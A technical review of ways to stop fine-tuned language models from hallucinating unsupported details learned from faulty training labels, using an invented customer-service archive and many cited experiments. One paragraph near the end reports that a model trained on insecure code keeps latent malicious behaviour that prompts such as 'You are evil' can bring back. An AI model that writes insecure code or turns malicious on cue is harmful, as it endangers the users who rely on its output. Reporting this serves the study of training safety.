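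Even a good ranking may not lead to a successful repair. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters abstained on unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers in those examples with abstentions worked, and worked better than doing the same to randomly chosen examples. Abstention is a broad habit that many examples may each teach a little, and including case numbers in replies could be similar.

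### When tracing is worth the cost

For case numbers and names, a direct check is better than tracing because it takes seconds, gives a reason for each flag, and removed faults more efficiently in the newspaper experiment. Finding unsupported reasons for a delay no longer requires tracing either, since a language model can judge them. At the price per response that Liu and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Sol, checking all 10,000 replies would cost about $41.

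Tracing also requires access to the model's parameters and, ideally, an early checkpoint. Scoring an archive of this size takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into correcting errors, choosing settings and retraining to see whether the deletions helped.

The contrastive method makes more sense when developers can recognise an error but can't say what kind of label causes it. Suppose the model keeps promising refunds, and a judge finds nothing wrong with the labels because the refund policy appears in every input. The company could correct 20 such replies, run the contrastive method and read the 50 highest-scoring training examples. If they all come from one team or one month, a simple rule can find the rest. This approach uses the top of the ranking, where Ladhak and colleagues found the method most accurate, and avoids deleting thousands of examples based on a score alone.

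Ranking training examples cannot help if the errors do not come from the labels. Ladhak and colleagues warn that their method may be of little use on clean, carefully edited data, where a model's errors can come from wrongly generalised patterns. The method will still list 500 suspect examples, because some examples always score highest.

A search of the fine-tuning labels would not find the source of a false statement that the model wrote itself during training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes such errors in six open models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The models often made false statements in their reasoning on the way to a correct answer, and the reward reinforced those too. In multiple-choice tests, the models later picked these false statements 4.8 percentage points more often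 than before, compared with 0.2 points for false statements that training had not rewarded. It made no difference whether the model had retracted the statement in the same reasoning.

The company should compare models trained on cleaned and uncleaned subsets before it traces anything. If it then deletes the traced examples and retrains, it should also train a control model on data with the same number of examples deleted at random. If both models invent names equally often, the company has not found the cause by tracing.

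## Deleting, rewriting or completing faulty examples

A company that has found its faulty training pairs can delete them, rewrite the unsupported part of the label, add the missing information to the input, or replace the missing value with an abstention. The best choice depends mainly on whether the model will have the missing information when it answers customers.

### Four repairs for one reply

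The agent replies to the customer whose kettle is late: "We're sorry your kettle is late. Your case number is 48210937. You will hear from us within two working days. Maria." The customer's message supports neither the case number nor the name.

| Repair | Input after the repair | Label after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the pair | None | None |
| Rewrite the label | The customer's message | "We're sorry your kettle is late. You will hear from us within two working days. Customer Service" |
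| Complete the input | The message, with "Case number: 48210937" and "Agent: Maria" | The agent's original reply |
| Abstain | The customer's message | "We're sorry your kettle is late. I can't see your case number here, but you will hear from us within two working days. Customer Service" |

Completing the input is appropriate when it lacks information that the agent saw and the company can supply, or text that the export software lost. The software must then supply the same field in live use. If the field is sometimes empty in live use, some training inputs should also have it empty, with labels that omit the number or say that it is missing. Otherwise, the model will have seen only replies that contain a number.

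In a variant, the label contains a placeholder, such as "Your case number is [CASE]", and the company's software fills it in, so the digits never reach the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (2024) describes a similar system for short descriptions of people and things. The system first writes a template with empty slots, then fills them from the input documents and corrects the values against an outside source of facts.

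Rewriting a label is appropriate when it contains details that the live system will never have, such as an agent's remark about a strike at the port, or when crowd workers or another model added a detail to an otherwise good answer.

An abstention is better when the customer needs the missing value. If a customer asks for the case number, a reply that ignores the question is useless. But if every apology in the training data mentions a missing case number, the model will also mention one to customers who never asked.

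Deletion suits pairs whose label has little to do with the input, such as an email that a script matched to the wrong message, or a summary of a page that the model can't open. It takes the least work, but it can remove most examples of one type. Suppose that 6,000 of the company's 10,000 pairs are complaints, and that 80% of the replies to complaints contain a case number, compared with 30% of the others. Deleting every pair whose reply contains a case number leaves 1,200 complaints and 2,800 other messages, so the share of complaints falls from 60% to 30%. The remaining complaints may also be unusual, for example because the agents settled them without opening a record.

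### A hundred summaries cleaned by hand

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether rewriting labels reduces hallucinations in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Their labels were summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. The model's input was only the section of the medical record that describes the hospital stay, so when doctors drew on other parts of the record, their summaries contained information missing from the input.

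Two sixth-year medical students, both among the paper's authors, marked the unsupported content in 100 of these summaries. They allowed general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed. They found 286 faulty passages, including 52 unsupported medical conditions, 35 times or durations and 34 details about medication. Only 15 passages contradicted the record. The researchers then removed or replaced all the marked passages by hand.

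They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B once on the 100 original summaries and once on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning, by putting five original summaries, five cleaned ones or none into its prompt as examples. Each version wrote summaries for the same 20 new patients, and the two annotators checked them without knowing which model had written which. The table gives averages per summary:

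| Model | Examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Unexplained medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, prompted | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Cleaning reduced Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without making it miss more key facts. Most of the improvement came from unsupported conditions, which fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, and unsupported medication details, which fell from 9 to 1. Other types hardly changed, and contradictions of the record rose from 3 to 4.

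The size of the effect is uncertain because the number of hallucinations varied widely from patient to patient. If the two sets of 20 summaries were independent samples, the margin of error for the difference of 1.05 would be about 1.4. The comparison is probably more precise than that because both versions summarised the same patients, but it is still unclear from this experiment whether cleaning removes a fifth of the hallucinations or more than half.

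GPT-4 did about as well with cleaned examples as with none, and the small differences between its three versions could be due to chance. With or without examples, it made fewer errors than Llama 2 trained on cleaned data. A company should therefore check whether a stronger model with a good prompt meets its needs before paying to clean its data.

### What the cleaning cost

The two annotators each spent 30 hours on the 100 original summaries, then another 6 hours settling their differences. If both took part in those discussions, finding the faults took 72 hours of work, or about 43 minutes per summary. Removing them took more time. Customer-service replies are shorter and their faults are easier to see, but cleaning a few hundred pairs by hand still seems more practical than cleaning 10,000.

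The annotators often disagreed. Their final list had 2.86 faulty passages per summary, of which each annotator had independently found only 1.55. A single annotator would therefore have left many faults in the labels.

Automatic detection was much worse. Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark the faulty passages in the doctors' summaries. With the best prompt, it reached 20.0% precision and 20.8% recall, counting partial overlaps with the annotators' passages. A program that looked for medical terms missing from the record had a precision of 7.4%. Newer judge models are better at deciding whether a whole text is faulty, but rewriting also requires finding which words to change.

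Developers who relied on the usual scores would have chosen the wrong model. Longformer, an older model trained on about 80,000 of the doctors' summaries, had the highest ROUGE-1 score at 43.8, compared with 40.6 for Llama 2 70B with 100 examples and 38.8 for GPT-4 with five. When the annotators rated summaries on five aspects of quality, GPT-4 did best on all of them. Llama 2, by then also trained on summaries with improved language, matched Longformer on most aspects and was more consistent with the record. Longformer had learned to write most like the doctors, including adding details from elsewhere in the record.

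### Rewriting labels automatically

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) deals with hospital data that was too faulty for simple deletion and too large to rewrite by hand. The input was all the notes from a patient's stay, and the label was a doctor's summary of the stay. Only 60% of the medical terms in the labels also appeared in the notes, and a program classified 59% of the label sentences (595,300) as unsupported.

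They had no examples of good rewrites, so they made some from the 417,318 supported sentences:

1. A model corrupted each sentence by deleting words and swapping in other medical terms.
2. A second model, the reviser, learned to restore the original sentence from the corrupted version and up to five related sentences from the notes. Training also lowered the probability of bad revisions.
3. The reviser then wrote ten versions of every unsupported sentence in the real labels, and a score for agreement with the notes picked one of them.

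One original sentence said that a patient with a cough had received two cough medicines. The notes mentioned the cough but neither medicine. The reviser kept the cough, removed the medicines and added that the patient had been on BiPAP, a breathing aid mentioned in the notes.

Adams and colleagues trained Longformer on the original labels, on the labels left after dropping the least supported ones, and on the rewritten labels. A clinician also rated summaries for ten patients on a scale from 1 to 5:

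| | Original labels | Worst labels dropped | Rewritten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms without support in the notes | 36.8% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Supported terms from the label that the summary includes | 48.2% | 46.9% | 57.1% |
| Consistency with the notes | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Dropping labels halved the rate of unsupported terms but made the summaries less fluent, probably because too few examples were left. Rewriting reduced the rate much further and also made the summaries more complete, since the reviser replaced unsupported terms with supported facts.

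However, the same term-matching method selected the sentences to rewrite and counted the errors afterwards, so the fall to 5.6% probably overstates the improvement. Measured with a separate entailment model, the gain was smaller but still large, with the share of supported sentences rising from 48.4% to 76.3%. The clinician's ratings for consistency also improved, although they come from one person and cover only ten patients.

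The lower rating for coherence may also be due to chance, but a plausible reason is that the reviser changed one sentence at a time without seeing the rest of the summary, so the result could jump between topics. A company that has a language model rewrite its replies should give the model the whole reply and have people read a sample of the results.

Examples rewritten by a different model may also be harder to learn from. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a model that describes images learned less well from examples GPT had rewritten than from examples in its own style, and its final loss was higher with the rewritten ones. If the model they plan to fine-tune is good enough, developers can try having it write the corrections itself.

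### Editing a dialogue dataset

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these repairs by hand. Ten trained crowd workers edited conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which an earlier study had found unsupported content in 62% of sampled replies. They had to remove unsupported content, add something the background text supported, and write a reply admitting ignorance where it held no answer. They could not simply copy the background text.

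In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. In the original reply, that speaker claims to love surfing. In the edited version, the speaker explains that a bot can't surf, then gives a fact about surfers from the background text.

The workers changed 21,447 replies, or 84.7%. They also had to edit 28.1% of the users' messages, because a user's next question often referred to something they had removed from the reply. Repairing one reply in a longer customer-service conversation may cause the same problem, so the later messages are worth checking.

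The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a small general language model, on the original and the edited conversations. Three people judged each of 200 replies per model:

| T5 trained on | Replies with hallucinations | Cooperativeness (1–4) | Engagingness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Edited conversations | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |

The edited training set was only about a third as large as the original, so the improvement did not come from more data. But T5 still hallucinated after training on it. In a check of 500 edited replies, only 5.6% had unsupported content, while T5 produced such content about four times as often. The remaining errors need another explanation, such as a weak model that fails to use the background text.

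The admissions of ignorance also seem to have helped. On 200 questions that the background text could not answer, the best model trained on edited conversations gave an appropriate reply 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original ones. The two models also differed in training method, so the edits may not account for the whole gap.

### Changing the input to match the label

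Correcting the input is sometimes easier than correcting the label. Dušek and colleagues did this with the E2E restaurant descriptions. Their script read the attributes out of each description and wrote a new input to match, leaving the description unchanged. If a worker had left out the price, the script deleted the price from the input. If a worker had written that a riverside coffee shop was in the city centre, the script changed the area in the input.

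After this repair, the simplest version of the text generator TGen got 0.97% of the attributes wrong on the original test inputs, down from 15.94%. A version that also checked its candidate outputs against the input improved from 4.27% to 0.12%. In 100 outputs that people read, omissions fell from 22 to none and slightly awkward sentences from 14 to 5. The repair led to these improvements even though the script itself got 4.2% of the attributes wrong.

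Almost all of the improvement came from fewer omissions. The simplest TGen had invented very little to begin with, and its rate of added attributes rose from 0.06% to 0.20%. Correcting only the additions in the training data left the total error rate almost unchanged, at 13.09%, while correcting only the omissions reduced it to 2.61%. The experiment is good evidence that repairing inputs changes what a model learns, but it shows little about invented content. A second generator, SC-LSTM, hardly improved, from 31.51% to 29.37%.

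Deleting unused fields from the input also teaches the model to mention everything it receives. This is right for restaurant descriptions, which should cover every attribute. But if a customer's record has 20 fields and the agent needed only three, the company should add any missing information to the input and leave the unused fields in place.

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) supplied missing information by adding the patient's previous scan and report to the input of a model that writes chest X-ray reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the model matched or outperformed earlier ones on every measure. But it also received other new inputs, such as a side view of the chest, so the results may not be due only to the previous scan and report. The overall scores also do not show how often the model invented comparisons with earlier scans.

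The model could also work without an earlier scan. On IU-Xray, a dataset without earlier scans, the radiologists' reports confirmed 71% of the model's sentences, compared with 53% on MIMIC-CXR, although the datasets differ in other ways. The training data may have prepared the model for missing scans, since only about a quarter of the examples included an earlier scan and report. A company that fills in the case number in every training input would not prepare its model for inputs that lack one.

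### Results on newer models

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) studied the same patient summaries as Hegselmann and colleagues and counted errors by the same rules. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 29 hallucinations on the test set with only a prompt and 57 after fine-tuning on the doctors' uncleaned summaries.

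The increase was in the kind of error that the labels contain. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, while contradictions of the record went from 8 to 7. Faulty labels therefore still harm a newer model, even though it makes fewer of these errors when it is not trained on them.

Seethakantha and colleagues built new training data from the model's own summaries instead of cleaning the doctors' summaries. A detector marked suspicious passages in each summary, and the model revised them. The researchers then used preference training to make the model more likely to produce the revised version than the first draft. This brought the count down to 15, and clinicians' average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5. Contradictions stayed at 8, so the drop came entirely from fewer unsupported additions.

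The experiment shows that a model can learn this task with far fewer hallucinations than it would by training on the doctors' labels. GPT-5 made 36 hallucinations with only a prompt, so using a more capable model was not enough to solve the problem. The experiment doesn't repeat the earlier comparison, because it doesn't include a model fine-tuned on cleaned doctors' summaries.

In retrieval-based systems, a search program adds documents to the input, and some may be misleading. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer from the correct document and ignore the misleading material. As judged by GPT-4o, factual accuracy improved substantially without a loss of helpfulness or depth. This agrees with the clinical results, but human ratings would be stronger evidence.

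### Whether cleaning makes outputs bland or incomplete

Maynez and colleagues' defence of true additions leads to a common objection to cleaning. If such additions improve answers, a model trained only on what the input supports might write short, dull ones.

Evidence from the repairs described here mostly contradicts this. In the patient summaries, cleaning did not change the number of missing key facts, although it made the text somewhat harder for patients to read. Rewriting the hospital labels made the summaries more complete. Raters found the model trained on edited conversations more engaging, although they rated engagement only in replies without hallucinations.

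That advantage did not hold in every kind of conversation. When Dziri and colleagues tested the model on TopicalChat, another dialogue dataset, it hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for a model trained on TopicalChat. But it scored lower on engagingness (2.20 compared with 2.56) and cooperativeness.

The risk of incomplete answers is greatest when the repair only removes text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured the loss for biographies that models write from memory. The researchers had Mistral 7B write biographies, split them into single claims, removed the claims that Wikipedia did not support and had another model join up the rest. If nothing was left, the label became a refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on the result:

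| Training labels | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Claims removed at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported claims removed | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's average biography contained roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones. Afterwards, it contained about 8 correct and 3 wrong. The biographies became much more reliable, but the number of correct claims fell by more than half.

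As a control, the researchers removed claims at random, regardless of whether they were true. This still raised accuracy by 24 points, so much of the improvement came from shorter answers and more refusals. Choosing the right claims to remove added another 16 points. The drop in length is larger than cleaning alone would cause, because the researchers cut all their training sets to the same number of claims to make the comparison fair.

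Developers can choose how much completeness to give up. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) builds labels from the model's own answers. It deletes wrong statements from biographies, but in a chain of reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". The developer samples several answers to each question and builds the label from one of the worse ones to train a more cautious model, or from one of the better ones to train a more forthcoming model.

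At the most cautious setting, Llama 3 70B's share of correct statements rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. Its answers were only 53% as complete as those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

Both experiments concern facts that a model has to remember, where caution means leaving out some it might have got right. Removing an invented case number loses nothing useful to the customer, because the model had no chance of guessing the real one. But cutting a whole sentence can lose something useful. If the agent wrote "Your kettle will arrive on Friday because the strike at the port is over" and the input gives the delivery date but doesn't mention the strike, the repair should remove the claim about the strike and keep the date.

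## Training on data that cannot be fully cleaned

Annotators needed 72 hours to find the faults in 100 patient summaries, so few companies can repair 10,000 labels by hand. Automatic checkers miss some faults. Developers can leave the faulty labels in the dataset and weaken their effect during training. They can ignore examples with a high loss, tag each input with an estimate of how faulty its label is, skip the unsupported words, or blend the labels with another model's predictions.

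### Ignoring the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news texts and headlines. They found that 35% of the headlines contained facts missing from the input, such as the "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft release. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Loss truncation uses this difference to ignore faulty examples without a checker:

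1. Train on all the data in the usual way for a while, because the losses reveal little at the start.
2. Look at the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that a chosen share $c$ of them exceeds.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above that value. Update the value every 10,000 examples.

The mathematical argument is that the ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a few labels that the model rates as nearly impossible can dominate training. Total variation distance, written TV, is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that never exceeds 1. Kang and Hashimoto prove that:

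$$\text{TV}(P_\theta, P_{\text{data}})^2 \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{kept}} \,\|\, P_\theta) + 2c + c^2$$

$P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of all the labels, and $P_{\text{kept}}$ is the distribution of those that remain after dropping a share $c$. The KL term is the amount by which the loss on the remaining labels exceeds its minimum. Suppose a model matches 80% of the labels perfectly and gives the other 20% a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite, although its distance from $P_{\text{data}}$ is only 0.2. With $c = 0.2$, the formula limits this distance to at most 0.66, so a low loss on the remaining labels still limits how far the model can be from the full dataset.

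Crowd workers rated how well the input supported each headline. The truncated model scored 3.79, the ordinarily trained model 3.51 and the human headlines 3.63. But the truncated model also sampled many headlines for each text and chose from the most probable tenth, so truncation may not explain all of the improvement. That model also ignored 60% of the training examples.

In the customer-service archive, a case number adds about 18.4 nats to a reply's loss, which would put many replies that contain one above the cut-off. Maria's name adds only 1.2 nats, no more than a slightly unusual word, because she signs 30% of the replies. The share $c$ of replies ignored also has to be large enough. If the company ignores 20% of its replies and every one of them contains a case number, half of the remaining 8,000 still contain one. If the model memorises the case numbers over several passes, their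 loss falls and the replies drop back below the cut-off.

### Testing the assumption about high losses

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested whether faulty labels have a higher loss. They fine-tuned BART on five datasets and counted a label as faulty if it contained a name, date, number or medical condition that the input lacked. After one pass through the data, faulty labels had a higher average loss than the others on all five datasets, but the losses of the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. On XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for faulty labels and 0.043 for the others.

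Ordinary words hide the difference because they make up most of a label. Flores and Cohan therefore ranked examples by the loss on names, dates and similar details alone:

$$s(x,y) = -\sum_{t \in E} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

$E$ is the set of positions in the label that hold such details. Training skips the whole example if $s$ exceeds the cut-off. On Cochrane, a set of medical abstracts with plain-language summaries, unsupported details had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33. On XSum, unsupported details had the lower average loss, at 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones. The BART model had been fine-tuned on XSum before the experiment, so it had probably learned to predict the unsupported details in that dataset.

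They also compared truncation with two kinds of cleaning, deleting each sentence with an unsupported detail or deleting the whole pair. The table gives the share of outputs with unsupported details:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and dates | Sentences deleted | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
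| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

MedEasi and ASSET contain simplified versions of difficult sentences. On MedEasi, plain loss truncation did better than either kind of cleaning, even though it needs no checker. The finer version of loss truncation did best on Cochrane and ASSET, but it cut ROUGE-L on Cochrane from 44.7 to 21.8, so the summaries may have lost useful content too.

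On CNN/Daily Mail, deleting sentences brought the rate 26.8 percentage points below that of loss truncation. On XSum, deleting pairs lowered it by only 3.3 points. XSum labels are one sentence long, so both kinds of cleaning remove nearly the same pairs, and the small difference between them means little.

The gap on CNN/Daily Mail is harder to explain. Neither cleaned version should contain unsupported details that the program can detect, yet one led to a rate of 32.0% and the other to 66.7%. One possible explanation is that deleting sentences shortens the labels, and a model that learns to write shorter summaries has fewer chances to get a name wrong. Flores and Cohan did not test this.

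### Tagging each input with the quality of its label

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) kept every training pair but marked each one to show how much of its label was unsupported. The method estimates this amount as a score from 0 to 1, sorts the pairs into five groups by score, and puts the group's tag at the start of the input. Training then proceeds as usual, and in live use the software always adds the tag for the cleanest group.

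The simplest estimate is the share of the label's words that do not appear in the input:

$$h_{\text{overlap}}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

$W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the input and the label. This estimate penalises paraphrases and sound inferences, so Filippova also compared two models. One learns to predict the label from the input, and the other learns from the labels alone. The score is the share of label tokens that the first model gets wrong and to which the second gives a higher probability than the first does.

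For example, suppose an infobox lists a person's profession as writer, and the label describes them as "a french writer". After "a", the model with the input gives "writer" a high probability and "french" almost none. The model without the input spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "french" a higher probability, and the word counts as unsupported. Another label described a man as a footballer and manager, which the infobox did not state directly. The label had a high overlap score, but its two-model score was zero because the infobox listed his clubs and his years as a manager, which together implied both jobs.

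For case numbers, an exact search is better than either estimate. Both models have to guess the digits, so chance largely determines which one gives the right digit a higher probability.

Filippova tested the tags on WikiBio, where 62% of the labels contain information missing from the infobox. Raters judged 200 sentences from each model:

| Training | Fluent | Faithful | Mostly or fully faithful | Infobox cells covered |
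|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tags made the sentences more faithful with little or no loss of coverage. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data worked less well. PARENT is an automatic score that compares a sentence with both the infobox and the label. Compared with training on all the data, PARENT precision barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, and recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. With tags based on word overlap, precision was 79.5 and recall was 40.9. These were small models without any general training, so they needed more examples than a current model would.

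Tags work because the model averages over training pairs that give it the same information to predict from, and the tag becomes part of that information. If no reply tagged "clean" contains an unsupported case number, the model learns not to write one after that tag.

But tags cannot make up for a poor checker. In the worked audit, 2.7% of the replies tagged "clean" would still be faulty, the same share as after deleting the flagged ones. Unlike deletion, tagging keeps the 2,600 flagged replies in the training data, so the model can still learn from them about products, tone and uncommon complaints.

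However, the model also learns the unwanted behaviour, and the wrong prompt can bring it back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related method, in which researchers trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. Without that instruction, the model rarely showed malicious behaviour, but the prompt "You are evil" brought it out fairly easily, and even "You write secure code" brought some of it back. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, raise the same objection to control tags. The company should therefore test whether a customer who quotes an old reply can make its model invent case numbers again.

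### Leaving unsupported words out of the loss

Token masking keeps the sound parts of a faulty label and stops training the model to produce the rest. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used this loss for each label:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

$M_t$ is 0 if a checker labels the word unsupported and 1 otherwise. The checker was a version of DAE, which classifies pairs of grammatically linked words. Goyal and Durrett trained it on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors. Versions trained on artificial errors had a balanced accuracy of 51% to 54% on real summaries, barely above chance, while the version trained on human annotations reached 79%. For single words, the best version had a precision of 62% and a recall of 84%, so more than a third of the words it flagged were not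 errors.

They fine-tuned three BART models on 50,000 XSum examples and had seven people judge 50 summaries from each:

| Training | Summary sentences with errors, according to DAE | Average human rating (share of "factual" votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Token masking | 61.4% | 46.5% |

Masking worked better than loss truncation according to both DAE and human ratings. The human ratings are the stronger evidence, because DAE was also used to choose which words to mask. But even the summaries from the model trained with masking received more "not factual" votes than "factual" ones.

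One reason may be that a masked word still affects training. It no longer counts as a target, but it stays in $y_{<t}$, the text from which the model predicts the following words. Suppose a reply reads "Your case number is 48210937. I have asked the depot to check the shelf", and the company masks only the eight digits. Training still raises the probability of "Your case number is", which the model then has to complete. If it writes a number, the rest of the label has trained it to continue as though it had opened the customer's record. The company should mask the whole sentence about the number, along with any later statement that depends on it.

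The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a model learns from masked names. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on answers about invented authors, and either masked the names or penalised the model for predicting them:

| Training | Outputs with an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
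| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The model trained with names masked rarely wrote them, but it could still answer many questions about the authors. When asked what Roshni Rahman is known for, it replied that "she" wrote chick lit. It had learned to connect each name with the words after it, as the experiment intended. The same connection is a risk for a company whose labels contain unsupported details after a name, because the model could learn those details too.

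Masking more of the training text can increase a model's wrong answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to answer a trivia question, check the answer with a second question and abstain if the results conflicted. The training texts contained the models' own wrong answers, which the researchers either trained on or masked. For Gemma 2 9B, masking them raised correct answers from 70.5% to 74.3% but also raised wrong ones from 6.6% to 9.7%. For Llama 3.2 3B, it raised correct answers slightly and lowered wrong ones from 14.9% to 12.4%. When the researchers masked everything up to the last wrong answer, Gemma gave 10.0% wrong answers.

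Developers should also check which tokens a general-purpose filter removes. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with several rules, one of which masks tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 95%, because these teach it nothing new. The full filter raised accuracy in mathematics and medicine by up to 13.7%. But in the customer-service archive, the 95% rule would remove the predictable words and keep the random digits, which is the opposite of what loss truncation does.

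### Penalising unsupported words

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, went further than masking. They had four open models write summaries and GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages. Summaries without marks served as ordinary labels. For the others, training lowered the probability of the marked tokens. The most effective of three methods was unlikelihood training, which uses this loss on the set of marked tokens $H$:

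$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The weight $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. As a token's probability approaches zero, the reversed loss falls without limit, whereas the unlikelihood penalty approaches zero. This difference may be why unlikelihood training was the least sensitive to the choice of $\epsilon$. All three methods improved faithfulness compared with training on the unmarked summaries alone, but the evidence comes from automatic scores, one of which again used GPT-4o.

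A penalty needs a more accurate checker than a mask does, because the model learns to avoid any good word that the checker flags by mistake. Wang and colleagues found that penalties on toxic passages also made their model worse at predicting harmless text from the same website. For case numbers, the penalty has to apply to the words that introduce the number, because penalizing a digit such as 4 only makes the other nine digits more likely.

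### Soft labels from a teacher

A soft label spreads the probability over several tokens, as predicted by a teacher model, instead of giving it all to one. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, added soft labels to the ordinary ones:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

$L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and $\alpha$ is its weight. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. Each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on Dolly. They tested the students on news summaries.

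The gains were small. On XSum, with the largest $\alpha$ tested for each student, the share of summaries that a trained detector classified as consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen 2.5. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains were 0.2 to 1.4 points. A second detector's scores rose for Qwen but fell for Llama 2 on both datasets. Nobody had established how many of Dolly's labels were faulty, so the experiment does not show whether soft labels counteract label-input mismatches.

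The effect on a mismatch depends on what the teacher has learned. Let $f$ be the frequency of a token in the labels and $q$ the teacher's probability for it. The combined loss is lowest when the student's probability is:

$$p = \frac{f + \alpha q}{1 + \alpha}$$

In the archive, the words that introduce a case number have a frequency of 0.6. A teacher fine-tuned on the same archive also gives them a probability of about 0.6, so the student learns about 0.6 for any value of $\alpha$. If the teacher was not trained on the archive and gives these words a probability of 0.01, the student's probability falls to about 0.31 when $\alpha$ is 1 and to 0.06 when $\alpha$ is 10. But such a teacher also pulls the student away from the company's style and house rules. Self-distillation to reduce forgetting uses a similar loss, and there too the student keeps the teacher's tendencies.

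### Choosing between these methods and cleaning

| Method | Checker | Setting to choose | Additional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | None | Share of examples to ignore | None |
| Control tags | One score per label | Number of groups | Two for the model-based estimate, none for word overlap |
| Token masking | Must locate the unsupported words | The checker's cut-off | The checker, unless a pattern search is enough |
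| Penalty | Must locate them with few false alarms | Strength of the penalty | The same |
| Soft labels | None | Weight of the teacher | A teacher, ideally without the fault |

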